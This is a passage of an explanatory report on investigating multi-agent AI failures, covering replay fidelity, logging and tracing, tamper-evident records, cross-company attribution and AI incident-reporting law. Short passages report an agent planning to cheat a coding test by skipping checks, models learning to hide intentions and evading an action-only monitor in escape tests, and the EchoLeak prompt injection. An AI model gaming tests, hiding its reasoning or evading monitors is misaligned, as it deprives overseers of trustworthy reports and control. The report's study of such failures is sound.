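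The researchers restored snapshots from 24 points and gave each copy the same seed as the original run. The five copies of each snapshot always agreed with each other, so a check that only compared copies would have found nothing wrong. But they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. Once the researchers also restored the position in the random number sequence, every copy matched the original.

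The final grade never changed, because the program kept retrying until each tool worked. An investigator who compared only the end results would have thought the restoration was perfect. The experiment doesn't show whether such differences would change what a language model does, but they probably would sometimes, since an agent may respond to a failed tool by trying something else.

The number of runs that count as restored also depends on what the investigator compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Under a strict standard that included all the printed text, they reproduced 42 runs, or 68 when they also reset the random numbers before every interaction. Most of the difference was harmless because it came from the expiry details of login tokens. When they compared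 only the databases and test results, they reproduced 66 runs without the resets and 70 with them.

In four of the runs, however, the printed text and test results matched but the databases held different data, including password-reset codes. One run passed every check under both methods, but its two reconstructions behaved differently afterwards. The agent had logged in 20 times, which produced the same token each time in one reconstruction and 20 different tokens in the other. Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token and tried to create a playlist with the first. The app rejected the request in one reconstruction and created the playlist in the other. An investigator who wants to continue a run therefore needs to check the parts of the state that later steps will use, even if they have had no visible effect so far.

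Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard to deal with such problems. An investigator who attributes an agent's behavior to something in its history should continue the same agent from the same restored state with only that thing changed, or use a method already validated against such experiments. The investigator should also report how closely a restored run with nothing changed matched the original, and decide beforehand how close a match is required. They found no such measurement reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed, including Shah's. They haven't yet applied the full standard themselves.

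The standard distinguishes two ways a restored agent can match the original. An investigator who compares individual runs step by step needs exact replay. One who compares rates, such as how often the supplier's agent does its check, only needs the restored agent to behave the same way on average. Matching on average is more realistic for most agents, because companies usually rent their models from a developer over the internet. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one such model, and none of the four replies they could compare matched. A model on a server they controlled gave the same reply all 34 times. Shah explains that the order in which a computer adds numbers affects how it rounds them, and that on a shared server the order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent these rounding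 differences.

### Changed models and other companies' agents

By the time of an investigation, the company may have replaced the model involved in the incident. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, tested whether a different model could stand in for the original. They collected failures by a small agent based on Qwen2.5-7B in simulated household tasks and listed several possible repairs for each failure. They then had various models continue the runs after each repair, and used the results to pick the most promising repair. They measured how well the original agent did with that repair.

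Repairs chosen with a larger Qwen model gave the original agent a success rate 25 percentage points lower than repairs chosen with its own replays. With a Llama model of similar size, the rate was 7 points lower. The worst substitute was the agent itself after one round of further training, which chose repairs that left the original's rate 55 to 60 points lower. The training had taught the new version to succeed without help in most of the places where the original needed it, so the new version did about equally well with good and bad repairs.

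Twenty replays of each repair with the larger model led to choices about as good as a single replay with the original agent. Even with the original model, setting the temperature to zero lost 13 points. All the models were small, and the losses were smaller in some other tasks (7 points for the larger model in a simulated online shop). But a company that investigates an incident with a newer version of its agent could conclude that a mistake was harmless, because the newer version recovers from it.

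The retailer would have a similar problem if the supplier refused to cooperate. It could build a stand-in for the supplier's agent from a similar model with guessed instructions, but how often the stand-in did its check would be weak evidence of how often the real agent does. The retailer also couldn't just reuse the supplier's recorded replies, because a reply confirming 100,000 trays makes no sense if the buying agent now orders 10,000. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, avoids this by having a simulated customer generate a new reply each time. In a real investigation, the equivalent would be for the supplier to run the version of its agent that handled the order.

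The retailer can still do part of the experiment alone. It can restore its buying agent to the point where the agent read the price list, rerun it repeatedly, and count how often it misreads the pack size. That would show whether the agent needs fixing, regardless of what the supplier's agent would have done next.

### Irreversible actions and cost

Investigators can't keep booking twenty real lorries to re-run an incident. Shah excludes tools with real effects and uses imitation ones in the demonstrations, and *ReplayRCA* can undo a refund only because its shop is simulated. An investigator of a real incident could disconnect the agent's tools and give it the recorded results instead. This works until the agent does something it didn't do the first time, because there is no recorded result for that action.

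It often helps to measure something that happens before the harm. To find out how often the supplier's agent would have held the order, the investigator can stop each run as soon as the agent holds or accepts it, so the freight company's agent never has to run. But such an experiment can't show whether a later agent would have caught the mistake.

Some runs can't be reconstructed even in favourable conditions. Shen and colleagues tried to reconstruct 94 runs of agents in sealed containers with no network connection, and succeeded with only 70. The other 24 printed values that changed every time.

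Their measurements also took an average of 331 continuations for each failed run. In their simulations, a schedule that used about half as many found the exact decisive step 16% of the time instead of 28%. Testing combinations of messages takes even more runs. With ten candidate messages, testing sets of up to three instead of up to two raises the number of sets from 56 to 176, and running each of those 20 times takes 3,520 runs.

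Rare mistakes take the most reruns to study. If the buying agent reads the pack size correctly in all 100 reruns, the investigator can conclude only that it probably misreads it less than about 3% of the time. It might misread one order in 50 or one in 5,000, and the difference would matter a great deal to a company that places thousands of orders a week.

A language model that reads the log could save some of this work by suggesting where to start. Shen and colleagues simulated a search that first tested the step GPT-6.1 Sol had named. This saved less than a tenth of the continuations because the model so rarely named the right step. But in *ReplayRCA*, the same model's suggestions raised the success rate by 45.2 points. The two studies used different tasks, but they also asked the model for different things. Shen's team asked for the first mistake, while *ReplayRCA* asked for one action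 that would rescue the run. An investigator with a limited budget should probably ask the model for a change to test.

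## What has to be recorded

An investigator can re-run the supplier's agent only if somebody saved the information it was working from. The investigation has to find out what happened, in what order, what information each agent had when it acted, and what would have happened otherwise. The order form and the lorry bookings show roughly what happened. For the rest, the companies need records that most software doesn't keep unless someone sets it up to.

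### Order without a shared clock

Every log has timestamps, but the companies' clocks may not match. Suppose the buying agent sent its order at 10:04:00 by the retailer's clock, and the supplier's agent received it at 10:02:00 by the supplier's. If an investigator combined the logs and sorted them by time, the order would appear to have arrived two minutes before it was sent.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport solved this problem in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) by defining order without using clocks. Event A happened before event B if:

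- A and B took place in the same process (here, the same agent) and A came earlier; or
- A was the sending of a message and B was its receipt; or
- a chain of such steps leads from A to B.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if no chain connects them in either direction. Even if they took place hours apart, neither can have influenced the other through the recorded messages. An investigator can therefore rule out an event as a cause if no chain leads from it to the failure. A chain doesn't prove that an event was a cause, because chains also lead from many harmless events to the warehouse overflow.

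The relation is also only as accurate as the record of messages. Lamport gives the example of someone who enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The system has no record of the call, so it may place the second request before the first. Agents that share a file or an allowance can also influence each other without a recorded message.

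To apply this relation, each agent keeps a counter, raises it by one at every event, and attaches the current number to each message it sends. An agent that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own number and the number in the message. If A happened before B, A always has the lower number. But an event with a lower number didn't necessarily happen before one with a higher number, since the two may be concurrent. Vector clocks, a later refinement, keep a separate counter for each agent and can distinguish ordered events from concurrent ones, but they make every message longer.

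Messages also limit how far apart the clocks can be. The supplier's clock must be at least two minutes behind the retailer's, because the order can't have arrived before it left. If the supplier's agent sent its confirmation at 10:02:30 and the retailer received it at 10:05:40, each by its own clock, the gap is at most 3 minutes 10 seconds. That range may be too wide. Suppose somebody at the supplier edited the price list at 10:01:00 by the supplier's clock, which was between 10:03:00 and 10:04:10 by the retailer's. The buying agent read the list at 10:03:30, so the times don't show which version it read. A saved copy of the page would show this without any need to compare clocks.

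### From Dapper to OpenTelemetry

Within one company, engineers usually reconstruct the order of events with distributed tracing. Google built an influential early system, Dapper, to follow a search request through the many programs that handle it. Each request gets an identifier, and each piece of work done for it, called a span, gets its own identifier and a record of the span that called it. According to *Dapper, A Large Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, the tracing software passes this information along whenever a program calls another or resumes a task later. The spans form a tree that shows which span called which, even if the machines' clocks disagree.

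Dapper keeps only a sample of requests, because recording all of them would take too much storage and slow the programs down. Even the sample came to more than a terabyte a day, according to High Scalability's *Paper*. Sampling works well for finding out why searches are slow, since there are plenty of slow searches to examine. It is much less useful for investigating one bad order. If three companies each kept 1% of their traces, chosen independently, they would have a complete record of about one order in a million.

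The Papers We Love summary of the design notes that tracing often identifies the slow component without proving the root cause, and that it can misattribute work that a program has combined from several requests. Agents routinely combine inputs. A buying agent that reads ten messages before placing an order may have acted on any of them, but a trace tree would connect the order to only one caller.

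OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives companies a common format for traces, builds on Dapper's ideas. Its conventions specify what software should record about each kind of span, including calls to AI models and agents. The AI conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026, according to Datadog's *Open Source Hub*. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), written for a company that sells tracing tools, reported in August that they were still in development and had no official release.

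The text from before the move requires surprisingly little. For a call to an agent, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* always requires only the type of operation and the model's provider. Software should add the agent's name and version, the model requested and any random seed if it has them. The agent's instructions, the messages the model received and its replies are opt-in, so the software leaves them out unless someone turns them on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also makes the details of tool calls opt-in. With these defaults, an investigator could learn that the buying agent had used its ordering tool at 10:04, and with which model, but not how many trays it had ordered.

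The project has good reasons for this. The content is often sensitive and bulky, privacy rules may restrict storing it, and an engineer who is allowed to see how fast a system runs may not be allowed to read customers' messages. For systems in real use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace.

Microsoft's *Design root cause analysis for agent failures*, a training unit about an invented online shop, illustrates how a bare trace can locate a fault without revealing its cause. Some customers' payments fail, but the payment agent is working properly. The traces show that failed checkouts spent 3.2 seconds in the pricing agent, compared with 0.45 seconds for successful ones. The deployment log shows that the pricing agent had received a new model two minutes before the failures began. The new model sometimes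 wrote "$99.99" where the payment software expected "99.99". The timings point to the right agent but can't show this formatting error, so the engineers also need the agent's output. Microsoft calls the difference between failed and successful checkouts "the smoking gun", which is too strong for a correlation. Replaying a failed request with both versions of the model, as the unit also suggests, would be a better test.

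### Records to keep, and why

The table lists the records that agents' owners should keep. Its last column is based on the two pages above and on OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which lists the fields that moved to the new repository.

| Record | What an investigator can't answer without it | OpenTelemetry before the move |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model, version and settings | Which system made the decision, and how often would it do the same again? | Model if available; most settings recommended |
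| Full text the model received | What did the agent know when it acted? | Opt-in |
| Messages sent and received | Where did the error enter, and which agent acted first? | Opt-in |
| Tool calls and results | What did the agent do, and what did it learn by doing it? | Tool's name recommended; details opt-in |
| Memory reads and writes | Did the mistake come from an earlier task? | No field |
| Permissions | Was the agent allowed to act alone, and who could have stopped it? | No field |
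| State of shared resources | Did another agent affect this one without sending a message? | At most, which data source the agent used |
| Random seeds | Did the re-run face the same chance events as the original? | If the request includes one |

According to Wang, the new repository covers memory. Permissions may take longer to cover. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that the agent identity fields show which software ran but not who authorised it or under what limits. A developer fixing a bug may not need that information, but the retailer would need it to find out why an agent could order a million tins without anyone's approval.

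A record of each shared file's creator and size would probably have shortened the AI Village's search for an invented contact list.

Even a company that kept every record listed in the table could miss the supplier's skipped check, because it left no entry. The supplier needs the software around the agent to record the result of every compulsory check before it lets an order through, even if the result is "not done". The agent shouldn't write this entry itself, since an agent that forgets a check will probably forget to mention it.

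### A minimum log for the tomatoes

The next table applies this to the original tomato order. The numbers on the left are Lamport's counters, which start at zero for each agent.

| Count | Agent | Event | What to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buying | Receives the retailer's request | The request for 100,000 tins, who made it, and how much the agent may spend without approval |
| 2 | Buying | Reads the price list | The text exactly as the model received it |
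| 3 | Buying | Sends the order | The order for 100,000 trays; the model, its settings and its full input |
| 4 | Supplier's | Receives the order | The order as it arrived |
| 5 | Supplier's | Reaches the size check | "Not done", the rule, and the past orders the agent could have looked up |
| 6 | Supplier's | Confirms the order to the retailer | The confirmation; the model, its settings and its full input; the agent's authority to accept |
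| 7 | Supplier's | Passes the order to the freight company | The message |
| 8 | Freight | Receives the order | The message as it arrived |
| 9 | Freight | Books twenty lorries | The weight calculation and the booking tool's reply; the model, its settings and its full input |

The buying agent receives the confirmation at count 7 as well. No chain of messages connects this event to the freight company's booking of the lorries at count 9, so the two events are concurrent. The lower count doesn't show that the retailer had its confirmation first.

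An investigator can find the misreading from the first three entries alone, and can restart the buying agent from count 2 and the supplier's agent from count 4 to estimate how often each would go wrong. The retailer should also record how much room the warehouse had that day, even though no agent looked at it. Without that figure, nobody can work out how many tins would have been too many, or whether correcting one fault would have been enough.

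### How much the records help

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the value of such records. They ran two multi-agent systems and one single-agent coding system on standard tasks and intercepted every request to the language models, so they had the inputs as well as the outputs. Of the 380 runs, 220 failed. For each failure, experts labelled the step at fault and the agent (or part of the system) responsible. The resulting benchmark, TraceElephant, also includes a working copy of each system so the failures can be re-run.

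A judge that could search the full trace found the right step in 30% of the failures. That share fell to 23% without general information about the system, such as its design and the agents' prompts, to 19% without the inputs at each step, and to 17% with only the outputs. Accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell less, from 66% to 54%. The paper's headline figure of 76% is the relative improvement from 17% to 30%. Chen's team also examined the older benchmark Who&When, which records only outputs, and concluded that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from those logs.

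Some of the benefit may come from the labels. The experts probably worked from full traces, so a judge with the same material would tend to agree with them more. Even with the full record, the judge missed about 70% of the steps, and letting it re-run parts of the failures raised its score only from 30% to 33%. In runs by Magentic-One, one of the three systems, it found 8% of the errors in the first third of a run, compared with 52% of those in the last third. Early mistakes, such as a badly divided task, may show no symptoms until much later.

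TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently from Who&When, as the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, the failure is attributed to that agent, because the run was still recoverable until then. In the original tomato order, that would be the supplier's agent, whereas Who&When's rule picks the buying agent. Even with perfect records, a company still has to decide which definition to use.

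Inputs matter because one wrong output can have several explanations. Ezell and colleagues divide an agent's own errors into four kinds, using the labels to describe behaviour without assuming a human-like mind. The buying agent might have overlooked the pack size (observation), seen it but misunderstood it (understanding), understood it but chosen the wrong quantity (decision-making), or chosen the right quantity but filled in the form wrongly (action execution). The order would look the same in all four cases, and also if the software that fetched the page was at fault and the words "tray of ten" never reached the model.

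Activity logs help to distinguish these errors, but other causes require other records. If the investigator suspects the agent's tools, Ezell and colleagues recommend checking each tool's version, its errors and its state before and after the agent used it. If the investigator suspects a problem in how the developers built the agent, the investigator needs documentation of its training and a log of changes to the model and the surrounding code.

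One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public notices describe what happened but leave out Copilot's inputs and reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. A repair for one of these faults might not fix the other.

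### What disappears first

Some of this evidence lasts for years and some for less than a second. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine kinds by how quickly they disappear, adapting a rule that computer crime investigators already use. From shortest-lived to longest-lived, they are the working memory of the AI chips, the text assembled for the model, messages in transit, the memory of the computer running the agent, stored logs, the document collections that agents search, agents' saved traces and memories, the model, and its training data.

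Investigators should first collect the most short-lived evidence they can reach. The evidence at the top of the list survives only if someone arranged to record it before the incident, so the ranking is perhaps more useful to people who design agents than to those who investigate them. The evidence at the bottom lasts, but it usually belongs to the company that developed the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. Only the model's developer can trace the behaviour to corrupted training examples. The firm that uses the assistant can rule out some explanations from its own logs, and a regulator who sees only the outputs can show that the pattern exists but can't explain it.

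They present their workflow as a first scaffold and haven't tested it on real investigations. The ranking will also vary between companies, because a deletion policy can destroy a log long before anybody edits a document collection. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. If the retailer and supplier started arguing six weeks after the delivery, a 30-day log would be gone. Ezell's team suggests keeping full logs for a set period, extending it once someone reports an incident, and starting with a longer period for agents that handle purchases or financial decisions.

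Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite the EU's AI Act, which applies in stages and requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. An agent that buys tomatoes would probably not count as high-risk.

### Written reasoning as testimony

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is often the most informative part of a trace. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that wrote out a plan to cheat on a coding test by skipping the checks on its code. Without that text, an investigator might have thought the agent skipped the checks by mistake.

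Investigators should treat a model's written reasoning as they would a witness's statement. It may be accurate, but it is incomplete, and the reasons a model writes down aren't always the ones that produced its action. Anthropic at first trusted such statements too much when it investigated Claude's break-ins. Training can make them less reliable. Ezell's team cites research in which developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, and the model learned to hide its intentions.

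Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. If so, written reasoning will probably become even less informative as models improve.

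Recording only agents' actions is no substitute for recording their visible reasoning too. In the institute's tests, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, and recent models more often got past a monitor that tracked only their actions. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

The reasoning is therefore worth saving and checking against the other records. If the supplier's agent wrote that the order was consistent with the customer's earlier ones, its tool calls would show whether it had looked at them. An agent that made the claim without looking needs a different repair from one that looked and misjudged the numbers. Even if the reasoning and the actions agree, the explanation is still a hypothesis, which the investigator can test by changing the supposed reason and running the agent again.

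### Storage, privacy and secrets

Full inputs take up a lot of space because most agents resend their whole history to the model at every step. Magentic-One's runs in TraceElephant averaged about 29 calls to a model. If a run has 30 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, saving every input in full would take 465,000 tokens, while saving each addition once would take 30,000. The investigator can rebuild any input from the additions, provided the log also records whatever the software shortened or left out.

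Recording also takes labour. According to a November 2026 OpenTelemetry blog post, connecting an agent framework to OpenTelemetry's conventions means finding the right places in the code, matching the framework's operations to the standard names, testing the result, and maintaining it as the framework changes.

Privacy is harder to deal with, because the material investigators most want includes customers' names, messages and purchases. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports contain only redacted logs, while developers keep the complete ones for investigators who ask. That won't work for every customer, because OpenAI and Anthropic have offered some approved customers agreements under which they store nothing by default. In those cases, a thorough investigation may be impossible.

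Logs also contain trade secrets. The full input to the supplier's agent includes the size at which it must hold an order for human review. A customer who learned that number could avoid review by placing orders just below it.

### Logs that someone has altered

A complete log is weak evidence if somebody could have rewritten it. Agents could have altered the message board that METR studied, and a company facing a large claim might be tempted to add a record of a check that never took place.

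A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. The software computes a fingerprint for each log entry e from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

h₁ = H(e₁)

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

If someone changes the fifth entry, the fifth fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any after it. However, a person who controls the log can recompute the whole chain. To make this detectable, the company can send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every hour. If anyone later alters an entry that fingerprint covers, the recomputed chain won't match the outsider's copy. Newer entries stay unprotected until the next fingerprint is sent. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the log's contents to the outsider.

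Deleting personal data would normally break the chain. The company can avoid this by replacing each eₙ in the formula with a fingerprint computed from the entry and a random number. The random number prevents anyone from guessing a short entry from its fingerprint. The company can then delete a customer's message and its random number, keep the fingerprint, and still prove that nothing else has changed.

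Digital signatures add proof of who wrote something. If the retailer signs its order with a secret key, the supplier can keep the signed copy and use it to disprove a later claim that the retailer ordered 10,000 trays. The supplier can't forge a different order either. But an agent that has broken into the system may be able to use the key, so the key and the logging software should be out of the agents' reach.

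Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend fingerprints and signatures for models and datasets too, which works well because these files stay the same. Memories and document collections keep changing, so an investigator can preserve only a snapshot. Investigators also have no established way to prove which version of a rented model gave a particular answer. The developer may have updated or withdrawn the model since, and an outsider usually has to take the version name on trust.

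None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything it should have. If the supplier's system recorded "check done" for every order regardless of what the agent did, the chain would be intact and the signature valid. The investigator could still detect the false entry by looking at the agent's tool calls, which would show that the agent never opened the customer's past orders.

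## Investigations that cross organisations

An investigator who doubts the supplier's record of its size check can compare it with the agent's tool calls, but only if the supplier hands them over. With a million tins in dispute, the supplier may not want to. The retailer then needs a contract that requires the supplier to cooperate, or a public authority that can compel it to.

### Three levels of shared governance

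Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents but accept common rules, which they may write together or take from an intermediary such as an online marketplace. In open environments, interacting agents have no common authority, and the safest policy is to assume that any unfamiliar agent may be hostile.

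A company that runs every agent involved can order its staff to produce the records, as AWS could after its outage. Members of a federated system can demand only the records that the shared rules entitle them to. In an open environment, a company has only its own logs and whatever the other parties volunteer, unless a court or regulator intervenes.

The tomato order would count as federated if the three companies traded through a marketplace that required members to keep logs and share them in a dispute, and as open if the supplier took orders from anyone who found its price list. A supplier that built an ordering agent for human customers might believe it governs the whole system, but as Reid and colleagues point out, that stops being true once a customer sends its own agent. The supplier's log might not show that the customer was an agent.

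They treat a company and the vendor of its AI model as jointly deploying one agent, so a company that rents a model remains under singular governance. That is reasonable for deciding who should control the agent. In an investigation, though, the vendor is a separate party that holds evidence the company can't see and has its own reasons for keeping it private.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the retailer logs a purchase as order 5512 and the supplier logs it as sale 88107. The supplier's entry lists the customer as "retailer, web account", an account that forty of the retailer's agents share. Both logs are complete, but an investigator can't use them to show which agent's decision led to the sale. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. Each company can account for its own agents, but nobody can link the two companies' records.

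Their remedy is a federated audit system. Each company keeps and cryptographically signs the part of the log that covers its own agents. A common identity system links every agent to an organisation that the others can verify, and any later tampering with the shared log must be detectable. An investigator could then start with the twenty lorries and work backwards. The freight company's entry would identify the supplier's agent and its message, the supplier's entry for that message would identify the buying agent, and the retailer's entry would lead to the original request. Route collectors let outsiders trace a leak in a similar way, but in the federated system the records stay with their owners until someone has a reason to ask for them.

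The signatures commit each company to its account, whether or not that account is true. If two companies sign conflicting accounts of the same message, the investigator at least knows to start with that message.

The companies would have to accept all this before anything went wrong, knowing that their logs might be used against them. A marketplace could make it a condition of entry. Two companies that trade directly would need to write it into their contract, including who may open the logs and how soon after a complaint each side must stop deleting them. Vendors could also make investigations harder by adopting different identity standards or implementing the same one differently. Reid and colleagues found no institution clearly responsible for making these systems work together.

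### What an agent identifier establishes

An agent identifier is a lasting label under which companies record what an agent does. To be useful in an investigation, it should distinguish individual copies of an agent as well as types of agent, and investigators should be able to trace it to a named owner.

Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which means identifying the agent that brought about the outcome, from principal attribution, which means identifying on whose authority it acted. An investigator can identify the agent but not the principal if the agent used an account that several people share, or if it serves a whole department and kept no record of whose task it was doing. Within one company, existing identity systems can prevent both problems.

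Some payment companies already identify agents across company boundaries. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can recognise that an agent rather than the cardholder made a purchase. That would settle a dispute over who made the purchase, but not one over why the agent chose the item.

In the tomato order, a good identifier would show that a particular copy of the retailer's buying agent sent the order. The supplier would then know whom to call and whose logs to request, but not whether the agent had misread the price list, received a garbled copy of it, or followed a mistaken instruction from its owner. The freight company's agent, which did nothing wrong, would be just as easy to identify.

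Authority can also change while an agent is working. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, and it closes a deal above the new limit. The identifier correctly names the company as the agent's owner, but the company had withdrawn permission for a deal that large. To find the cause, investigators have to look at when the agent checked its limit.

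Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They recommend recording the identity behind every tool call and whether the agent was using a person's permissions or its own. They also recommend tracing which person or agent first set the task, because the fault may lie with whoever set it, with whoever carried it out, or in the communication between them.

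Identifiers help least when an agent is in a system it isn't authorised to use. Hugging Face would have saved days in July 2026 if the agents in its systems had carried OpenAI's name, but an intruder using stolen passwords appears under someone else's name. Even with OpenAI's name, investigators would have needed the message board and the transcripts to explain the attack.

### What each investigator could conclude

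Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three kinds of access. White-box access includes the model's internals and training data. Grey-box access covers the records of the deployment, such as prompts, logs and tool calls. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. They define each kind by what an investigator can reach, regardless of the investigator's job, and acknowledge that real access is often mixed. The retailer, for example, has grey-box access to its own agent and black-box access to the supplier's.

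The table applies the scheme to the original order, assuming that the retailer rents its model and that the regulator has no power to demand records.

| Investigator | What it could conclude | What it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the buying agent's model | How often this version misreads this price list, if the retailer supplies the agent's input; whether an update made the mistake more common; perhaps which training data contributed | Whether the supplier's agent did its check |
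| Retailer | That the correct pack size reached the model and the agent still ordered ten times too much | What in the model's training led to the mistake; why the supplier accepted the order |
| Regulator | That the order didn't match the request, and whether similar test orders go wrong now | Whether the model misread the page or never received the pack size; whether today's agents are the ones that handled the order |

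In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of a financial assistant, the model's provider reaches a high-confidence conclusion, the firm using the model a medium-confidence one, and the regulator a low-confidence one. The final report grades each claim separately, which is worth copying. But the ranking depends on the question. To establish whether the supplier's agent skipped its check, the supplier's ordinary logs are better evidence than the internals of any model. Even on questions about the model, Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that methods for tracing behaviour to training data give indications rather than proof.

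They also found no standard procedure for getting evidence from a model's provider. A regulator that can see only outputs has to rely on the provider's goodwill, unless it has the legal power to demand more evidence.

### The law in December 2026

Several laws now require companies to report AI incidents, though some haven't taken effect yet.

| Rule | Status | Who reports, and when | What it requires on causes |
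|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Applies since 2 August 2026, but the rules on which systems are high-risk start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest | Providers of high-risk systems, within 2 to 15 days | An investigation; no root cause analysis by name |
| EU code of practice | In use; voluntary | Makers of the most advanced models, within 2 to 15 days | A root cause analysis |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models, within 15 days | A short description of the incident |
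| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, within 72 hours | A short description of the incident |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Mostly from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, within 72 hours | Largely modelled on the other two states' laws |

According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a provider must investigate a serious incident without delay. Before it tells the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction helps investigators by preserving evidence. For example, a company that rewrote its agent's instructions the morning after an incident could make it impossible to re-run the original decision.

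The article may have nothing to apply to yet, because the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, shows that the delay covers the classification of high-risk systems as well as the duties attached to them. It therefore covers the logging rules and the duty of a company that uses a system to tell the provider about a serious incident. This reporting duty is one of the few that would require one company to give information to another.

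When the rules take effect, reports on two agents in the same incident may go to different authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office now supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities remain responsible for most others. National authorities must pass reports on to the Commission, so its staff could at least notice when two reports describe the same event.

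The duty to report also depends on harm. Pustozerova and colleagues note that Article 73 doesn't cover a flaw or break-in that hasn't led to one of the harms listed in the Act, even if it would have been a useful warning.

Only the EU's code of practice clearly requires a root cause analysis. The code gives makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" a way to comply with the Act, and its drafters assumed that this would concern just 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to describe the chain of events, the model's outputs that led to the incident, and what contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The first report can omit the root cause analysis, but the final report must include it and is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Signatories keep their records for at least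 five years, and a report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing.

This is the nearest thing in AI law to an engineer's postmortem, but it centres on one model. The maker of the buying agent's model could explain the misreading, and would have to report the rest of the chain only to the best of its knowledge. If the supplier's agent ran on another signatory's model, there would be two root cause analyses, one for each model. The code does require signatories to make it easier for users and downstream companies to report incidents, which may supply some of the missing information.

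The American laws require much less. According to CounselStack, a report under SB 53 gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

IRMI lists the same four items for New York's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, contrasts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, New York developers have 24 hours to alert an authority. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that developers may amend their report as they learn more.

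The state laws are aimed at catastrophes. An analysis for the California Assembly describes these as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a failure that leaves a yard full of tomatoes is far below the threshold. Outsiders may learn little even about incidents that qualify, because California's *SB 53* exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The public will have to rely on yearly summaries without names, the first due on 1 January 2027. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also describes the consequences of a report as unclear.

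Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit from 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a summary. An audit might reveal that a company keeps poor records, but it covers only one developer and doesn't investigate a particular incident.

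These rules can apply to an incident that involves several companies, since each company they cover must report its own part. But none of the rules appears to make anyone responsible for combining the parts into one account.

### The inquiry into Rogers

Telecom regulators have stronger powers. On 8 July 2022, the Canadian company Rogers lost its mobile and internet networks across the country for about a day. The outage cut off more than 12 million customers, and many couldn't call the emergency services. During an upgrade, staff had removed a filter that limited the routing information reaching the core routers, and the routers crashed under the load.

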